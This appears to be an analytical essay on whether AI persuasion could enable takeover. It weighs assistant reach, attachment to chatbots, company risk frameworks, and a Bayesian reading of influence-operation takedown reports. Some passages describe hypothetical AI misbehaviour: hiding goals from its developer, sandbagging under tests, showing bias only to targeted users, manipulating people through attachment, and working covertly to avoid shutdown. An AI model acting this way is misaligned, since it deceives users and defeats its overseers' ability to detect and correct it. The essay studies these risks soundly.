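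Some people doubt that AI will become exceptionally good at this kind of persuasion soon. In the comments on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader expected superhuman mathematics to arrive long before superhuman persuasion, partly because a persuader may wait a long time to find out whether an attempt worked. But the reader was unsure, because language models already argued so well. Barnes took nearly the opposite view in 2021, arguing that developers can ask people whether a reply convinced them, which is quicker and cheaper than having an expert check whether it was correct.

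The evidence supports Barnes on short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used data from past conversations to make a small model much more persuasive. Nobody has published similar data on influence that builds up over a year and ends with a major decision, and such data would be slow to collect. The reader's point about slow feedback therefore still applies to this long-term influence, which would matter most in an attempt to win over key people.

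### Assistants that already have an audience

Most operators in the takedown reports had to find readers for content that nobody had asked for, whereas people go to AI assistants on their own. In its recap of a developer event in September 2026, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion, or about 15% of the world's population. A month later, PPC Land reported Alphabet's announcement that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two totals can't be added together, because some people use both and one count is weekly while the other is monthly. ChatGPT's growth has been slower than Altman thought possible in October 2025, when about 10% of the world used it each week and he suggested that the share might reach 30% within a year.

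Suppose 1% of an assistant's 1.2 billion weekly users ask about a disputed policy, and the assistant argues for one side. If 5% of them come to support that side and still do weeks later, as in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the assistant will have persuaded 600,000 people through one week's conversations. The same researchers' figures implied that an advertisement shown to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. The estimate for the assistant is rough because the 1% is invented, and a model that argued so openly would soon attract complaints. But the effect on each person is the same in both calculations, so the larger result comes entirely from distribution.

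Bostrom considered the possibility that developers would confine an AI to an isolated computer, which it would first have to escape. Today's assistants talk to the outside world from the day of their release. To take power through these conversations, an AI would need to have goals of its own, pursue them consistently across many separate conversations and keep the company that runs it from noticing. The company doesn't face these obstacles. It controls what its assistant does, at least in principle, and could slant the answers to promote its own views or a government's. Large-scale influence therefore seems easier for a company to achieve than for the AI itself.

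People also seem to trust these products. Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that users consistently named ChatGPT as the technology product they trusted most, even when it made more mistakes. Cowen had found almost every meal and hotel on a trip through France and Spain by asking GPT-5. Asking for a restaurant recommendation is low-risk, because the traveller soon finds out whether it was any good. A voter who asks which party's tax plan will create more jobs may never find out whether the answer was right. Barnes's scenario depends on people coming to trust an assistant through questions they can check, and then continuing to trust it on questions they can't.

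Relying on AI can also give it power without changing anyone's beliefs. Altman said it would be a disgrace if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and expected AI to run most of a significant division within a few years. Managers who delegate decisions to AI because the results are good haven't been manipulated in any ordinary sense. But if nobody checks those decisions, an AI system with the wrong goals would have much less need to persuade anyone. Altman also expected people to keep trusting other people more than AI, even where the AI was better, which would slow this delegation.

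It can be hard to tell when helpful advice becomes manipulation. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), in work from Google, distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on facts and sound reasoning, from manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. An accurate assistant will, and should, change many opinions through rational persuasion. If a study found that users' views had moved towards their assistant's, that alone would not show that anything had gone wrong. Researchers would also need to know how the assistant had changed those views and whether users could still reach a different conclusion.

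### Attachment to a chatbot

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users who liked the older model protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. The company gave way within days and restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, although the model had not argued for its own survival.

This is the clearest sign so far that attachment to an AI can affect decisions about it. But the protest does not show how many people were attached, because a small group can protest loudly and some customers had practical reasons to prefer the old model. Restoring it was also an easy commercial choice. A company that withdrew a model because it was dangerous would have a far stronger reason to refuse to bring it back.

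Barnes had imagined a more deliberate version in a pessimistic scenario set ten years ahead, where companies that face unwelcome regulation have their companion chatbots tell users that they are afraid of being modified or shut down. Barnes noted that some users of Replika, a companion app, were already urging others to close the app properly because their Replika had said it suffered when left alone. A commenter on the post asked GPT-3, then a recent model, for its opinion of such regulation. Of its five answers, two supported the regulation, two opposed it and one was confused.

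An AI that manipulates people through their attachment to it needs a mass audience only if it aims to create public pressure. For other aims, one strongly attached employee could matter more than a million mildly fond customers. The AI doesn't have to change anyone's political views in either case. Someone who would never switch parties for a partner might still break a rule to protect one. The finding that couples rarely change each other's political views, which Simon and Altay cite against the danger of companion chatbots, is therefore relevant to only part of the problem.

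The most severe reactions seem to be rare. Altman called chatbot-related psychosis "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing", and spoke of a few basis points of people who were already close to losing touch with reality. Each basis point (one in 10,000) of 1.2 billion users would be 120,000 people. That is a lot of people to protect, but influence over them isn't a route to power by itself, since they would have nothing in common except their vulnerability. Altman also said that OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT to protect such people annoyed most of its users. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep their safeguards light.

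### Why the audience might not be captive

An assistant has an audience only as long as people keep using it. Altman argued that if ChatGPT took money to rank a worse hotel above a better one, the damage to users' trust would probably be "catastrophic". A provider that used its assistant to influence politics would run the same risk, since a user who noticed a slanted answer about immigration might also stop believing its answers about medicine. This risk gives companies a reason to be careful about bias, but only bias that users can notice and dislike. Many people enjoy hearing that they are right, and Barnes expected assistants trained on users' feedback to learn to give users the best arguments for what they already believed.

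Leaving an assistant also gets harder as it handles more of a person's life. Altman wants OpenAI's product to connect to all of a customer's services and learn about the customer over the years. Someone who switched to a rival would then have to start again with an assistant that had none of that history. Barnes predicted this kind of lock-in, and the protests over GPT-4o suggest that some people resist even a change of model within the same app.

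Rival assistants offer some protection. Altman's accidental takeover scenario depends on the whole world talking to one model, but ChatGPT and Gemini each have about a billion users. If one began promoting a strange idea, the other could contradict it. This protection works best against a bias specific to one company's models. Models trained on much the same text could share a mistake, and most people don't ask a second assistant to check the first.

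Outsiders can also test assistants directly, which is much easier than looking for a small change in public opinion. Suppose a fair assistant would favour each side of a dispute in half of its answers, but the one being tested favours the left in 60%. A tester would need only about 194 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. At 51%, the tester would need about 19,600, which a computer could still collect cheaply. Several organisations already do similar work, as Demos did with Russian claims.

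The calculation assumes that testers can agree on what a fair answer looks like, and that the assistant treats them like everyone else. An assistant that adapted to each user might show its bias only to people it expected to influence. A model might also recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "sandbagging", or behaving differently in safety tests than in real use, as an area that needs more research. Independent tests are therefore a good defence against a crude bias that affects everyone, but not against an AI that hides what it is doing.

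### How companies have treated the risk

AI companies publish frameworks describing which abilities they test for before releasing a model and how they will respond if it proves dangerous. OpenAI's first framework tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Its highest level for persuasion, "critical", meant a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. None of the experiments comes close to showing that ability.

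In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The new framework tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without going through them one by one, and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

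The decision divided outside experts. One critic told Fortune (2025) that it was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. An anonymous AI safety researcher found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its ordinary usage rules. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with parts of the problem but did not think this excused OpenAI. He also reported a recommendation from o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

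The criteria suit some of the four routes better than others. A slow change in public opinion is neither immediate nor easy to measure, so it fits poorly in a list built around sudden disasters. A successful takeover would certainly be severe and might be irreversible, so it could fail the criteria only on other grounds, such as plausibility or measurement. OpenAI's new framework still touches on manipulation of a few key people, under other names. Its research categories include a model's ability to undermine safeguards through deception and its ability to work for long periods without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed" (tricking people into giving access or information).

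Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the other direction that September, announcing that its own framework would cover harmful manipulation, with a warning level for models whose manipulative abilities could add to expected harm "at severe scale". It said this would put into practice its research on how AI manipulates people. The company also extended its plans for models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. In 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at the company published their manipulation experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that they consider the risk at least partly measurable.

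Setting a threshold is difficult because influence can be good for people. The University of Birmingham quotes Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, who gives the example of an AI that persuades someone to eat better. A model that could get millions of people to stop smoking would probably also be good at getting them to do harmful things, so a test of persuasive ability alone can't separate a useful product from a dangerous one.

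Californian and European rules have since led OpenAI to take up the subject again. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet those rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks and defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. But it calls OpenAI's approach to this risk "exploratory" and sets no danger levels for it, though it sets three for cyberattacks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still working out how to assess this one. It prefers to monitor what happens after release instead of testing models beforehand.

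In August 2026, within days of its latest tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model, Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's published frameworks don't define a level of manipulative ability that would set off a similar alarm.

Monitoring after release makes sense for influence operations, and the takedown reports are its main public result. It can also work for assistants, since a company can study its own assistant's conversations at a scale no outside researcher could match. But investigators looking for misuse start from suspicious customers. If the assistant itself were slowly influencing its users, the customers would all look normal, and the company would have to examine the assistant's advice across millions of conversations to find the pattern.

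## How far low reach should change an estimate of the risk

Takedown reports are mainly evidence about attempts to sway the public through unknown accounts. Anyone who already had a view of the danger from AI persuasion still has to decide how much these reports should change it.

Low reach is evidence that AI is not highly persuasive only if highly persuasive AI would have brought the operators more readers. Suppose a woman writes to an old friend, gets no reply and wonders whether the friend is angry. Normally the silence suggests that the friend is, because friends who aren't angry usually write back. During a postal strike it is almost no evidence of anger, because no reply would arrive either way.

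### Bayes' rule and an illustration

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It works with odds, meaning the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false).

Statisticians call the fraction at the end the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the estimate does not change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), people who start from different estimates can still agree on how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence.

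This example uses illustrative numbers. H is the hypothesis that current AI greatly raises persuasive effect, and E is the fact that most AI-assisted operations reached few people. The starting estimate for H is 30%, so its odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43.

Suppose first that distribution decides reach. Posts from accounts without followers then go unread, however good they are, so low reach has a probability of 0.90 if H is true and 0.95 if H is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so the odds of H fall to 0.41 and the estimate drops from 30% to about 29%.

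Now suppose that content determines reach, because readers pass on whatever impresses them. Highly persuasive AI should then have attracted some large audiences, so the probability of low reach is only 0.30 if H is true, but still 0.95 if H is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.32, which lowers the estimate to about 12%.

Most people will be unsure which of these is right. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that content determines reach should put the probability of low reach, given H, at 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.75, which lowers their estimate to about 25%.

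| Starting estimate | If distribution decides | If content decides | One-in-four chance that content decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 12% | 25% |
| 70% | 69% | 42% | 65% |

The lower row is for someone whose starting estimate comes from the experiments, in which AI out-argued elite debaters in text chats. Those experiments measured persuasive effect directly, so they should normally affect the estimate more than low reach does.

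Low reach is some evidence against powerful AI persuasion, even if a believer in it always expected these operators to fail. As the website Read the Sequences explains, evidence that is likely under one hypothesis still counts against it if the evidence is more likely under a rival. In the first case above, the believer expected low reach with 90% confidence and still has to lower their estimate by about a percentage point.

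Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about the probability that operators with highly persuasive AI would still have found few readers. The Fish Food tweets suggest that this probability is high, because how many views they got depended largely on who posted them. But the 2024 hoax about a Russian troll spread from a post that hardly anyone had liked, which suggests that the probability is somewhat lower.

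### Why dozens of reports are not dozens of observations

The example treats the whole record as a single observation. Applying the likelihood ratio again for every failed campaign would quickly give absurd results. Twenty failures would take the estimate from 30% to about 13% even if distribution decides reach. If content decides reach, three failures would take it to about 1%.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the campaigns are independent once we know whether H is true, so that one failure makes the next no more likely. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) shows how this condition can fail, using the example of two doctors who make the same diagnosis. They may have used the same test results, talked to each other or had similar training. Takedown reports are connected in all three ways.

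Some reports concern the same people. Stop News appears in OpenAI's reports for 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI linked the operators of A2Z to a campaign that Anthropic had exposed. Nine-emdash Line and Tech and Tariffs may also be connected, since accounts from both shared material depicting President Marcos of the Philippines taking drugs, but OpenAI did not consider this enough to establish a link.

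The companies also share information with each other. Meta found the International Burke Institute's accounts after a tip from OpenAI, so its report doesn't count as an independent discovery of a second failed campaign.

The operators' shared methods are the closest parallel to the doctors' training. OpenAI describes operators who typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. They use the same few platforms, which delete their accounts for similar reasons. One company's staff also rate most of the results on the same scale.

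A flaw in a shared method can undermine every report that relies on it. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of an intelligence agency that receives several reports of weapons of mass destruction in a foreign country. The reports seem to confirm one another until the agency learns that all the sources took the same flawed approach. Similarly, if the Breakout Scale doesn't capture influence in private conversations, every assessment that uses it will leave that influence out.

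Shared methods don't always weaken the evidence. Pilditch and colleagues point out that repeated results from one instrument can also increase confidence that the instrument works. OpenAI gave Dark Clark a Five on the same scale that had produced so many Ones and Twos, which shows that its investigators can recognise a public breakout when they find one. This makes the earlier low ratings more credible as measures of public spread, but not of private influence.

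The record still counts as more than one observation. A Rwandan election network, a Philippine marketing company and a group promoting gambling sites had different clients and aims, and they might have failed for different reasons. But if they all failed because they had no audience, the 20th failure was almost certain after the first 19 and adds very little evidence. Nobody can calculate exactly how many independent observations the reports amount to. Pilditch and colleagues argue that current Bayesian methods can't properly handle even a small network of sources that talk to one another.

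### Which explanation the 2026 ratings favour

By October 2026, four operations had reached Category Four or Five. The explanations for low reach would have led people to expect different things.

If audiences have little demand for propaganda and AI can't change that, ratings should have stayed low as the models improved. The breakouts count against this prediction. A defender of this view can reply that getting an article published is different from getting people interested in it, as the weak response to the Iranian articles shows, and that the Peruvian school hoax became news in Poland because it touched an old grievance. Demand may help explain which fakes spread, even though low demand didn't keep all of them small.

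If the problem was distribution, operations that used someone else's audience should have spread widely, while those that relied on their own accounts should have stayed small. This is roughly what happened. The best comparison is within Bogus Bylines. Bot Mutiny reports that its articles reached Category Four and its comments only Category Two. The same operators used the same company's AI for both, so neither explains the gap. However, the texts were very different, and the scale itself gives higher ratings to articles in the media.

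In 2024, Ben Nimmo predicted that operators without distribution would struggle. A run of popular posts from unknown accounts would have contradicted that forecast. He also warned, as KQED reported, that operations can fail for years and then suddenly break out "if nobody's looking for them", but almost any record of reach would be consistent with that warning.

The way Dark Clark was discovered gives some support to the view that the reports miss important influence, though that view didn't clearly predict a rise in public ratings. The school event and the Polish politician's reaction were already public, but no one had traced the campaign to Russia. OpenAI did so through memos that the operators had written with ChatGPT, and Darren Linvill told NPR that this "helped get them caught". If the operators had written the memos themselves, the record might not include its only Category Five operation.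 This suggests that other successful operations remain unknown, but not that AI made them successful.

A lack of visible influence is also not proof of hidden influence. *Read the Sequences* discusses Earl Warren, a Californian official who argued during the Second World War that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was itself ominous. A secret network might delay its sabotage, but a lack of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network. Similarly, secret persuasion could succeed without visible signs online, but the lack of signs is evidence of secret persuasion only if it is more likely with such persuasion than without it.

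On balance, the 2026 ratings modestly favour distribution over weak demand as the explanation for low reach. If they reduced the chance that content decides reach from one in four to one in ten, the estimate in the example would end at about 27% instead of 25%. The breakouts would raise the estimate by making the earlier failures less informative, even though they don't show that AI persuaded anyone.

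### From present models to future ones

The calculation is about current AI, but a takeover by manipulation would probably involve later systems. The result applies to them only if whatever limits persuasion today also limits better models.

People who attribute low reach to weak demand have reason to accept this assumption, because a more capable model would face the same indifferent public. Much of AI's advantage over skilled debaters also seems to come from how much it can say in a short time, and readers can take in only so many claims. But AI still beat those debaters, which suggests that trained humans hadn't reached the limit of persuasion.

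Those who blame the campaigns' failure on distribution would say that it gives us little to extrapolate from, because the campaigns never tested how persuasive today's models are. They might also expect future models to improve reach, for example by pitching articles to hundreds of editors without human help. But editors would still have limited space, and some would start checking who their contributors were.

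Someone who thinks the reports miss the most important operations would expect the reports to become less informative as models improve. OpenAI says that even a supporting use of AI can expose a broader operation, as it did with the International Burke Institute. But this exposure depends on operators using a model whose developer can see their requests. As open-weight models get better, careful operators will have less reason to take that risk.

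Low reach is weaker evidence about future AI than about current AI, because models can become persuasive later even if they aren't now. Suppose future AI has a 95% chance of being highly persuasive if current AI already is, and a 40% chance if it isn't. With a starting estimate of 30% for current AI, the chance for future AI is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40, or about 56%. If low reach reduces the estimate for current AI to 25%, the chance for future AI falls only to about 54%.

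### From human operators to an AI acting for itself

Humans directed the operations in the takedown reports. The failures of those operations are evidence about an AI with its own goals only if it would use similar methods and meet similar obstacles.

The AI would have some advantages over the humans. It would have no daily quota to fill and no superior to impress, and it could keep up thousands of long conversations at once. But the humans had money, legal identities and in some cases probably the protection of a state, and the AI would have to hide its plans from the company running it.

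Dark Clark's research centre had an invented manager, which shows that people will work for someone who doesn't exist. According to Johnson, the operators used ChatGPT for reports that discussed pay scales and whom to hire or fire. An AI that needed human helpers could try the same deception, although in this case humans paid the wages and presumably made the decisions.

The clearest evidence that AI is taking over more of an operator's work comes from hacking. Anthropic (2026) reports that publicly available systems such as PentAGI can automate every step of an attack, and that AI has become increasingly autonomous in cyber operations. But human operators, from state services to lone individuals, were still behind the attacks. An AI that carries out a task without help does not necessarily choose the goal, and much of hacking involves getting past software rather than winning someone's trust.

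A person who blames weak demand would say that an AI with a network of fake accounts would probably fail as A2Z did, because it would be addressing the same public. This is a good argument about mass campaigns, but it hardly applies to an AI that advises one official every day. A person who blames distribution would say that the risk depends on the AI's access. An AI inside a popular assistant would already have the audience that the operators lacked, but an AI working on its own with new accounts would be in much the same position as they were. Someone worried about hidden influence would add that an AI trying to avoid shutdown would have every reason to work in private, where takedown reports would not measure its reach.

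To extend the illustration, suppose the chance of takeover by manipulation is 4% if future AI is highly persuasive and 1% if it isn't. The takedown record then lowers the overall chance from about 2.7% to about 2.6%, or to 2.4% if it is certain that content decides reach.

A sceptic could reasonably choose numbers that give the record much more weight. They could assume that future AI will be highly persuasive only if current AI is, and that takeover by manipulation requires such persuasion. The risk then falls in the same proportion as the first estimate, by about a sixth if there is a one-in-four chance that content decides reach, and by 60% if content certainly does. To defend the 60% reduction, the sceptic would have to show that compelling messages spread on their own, that better models won't become much more persuasive, and that an AI couldn't get what it wanted through ordinary persuasion,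 payment or people's reliance on its advice.
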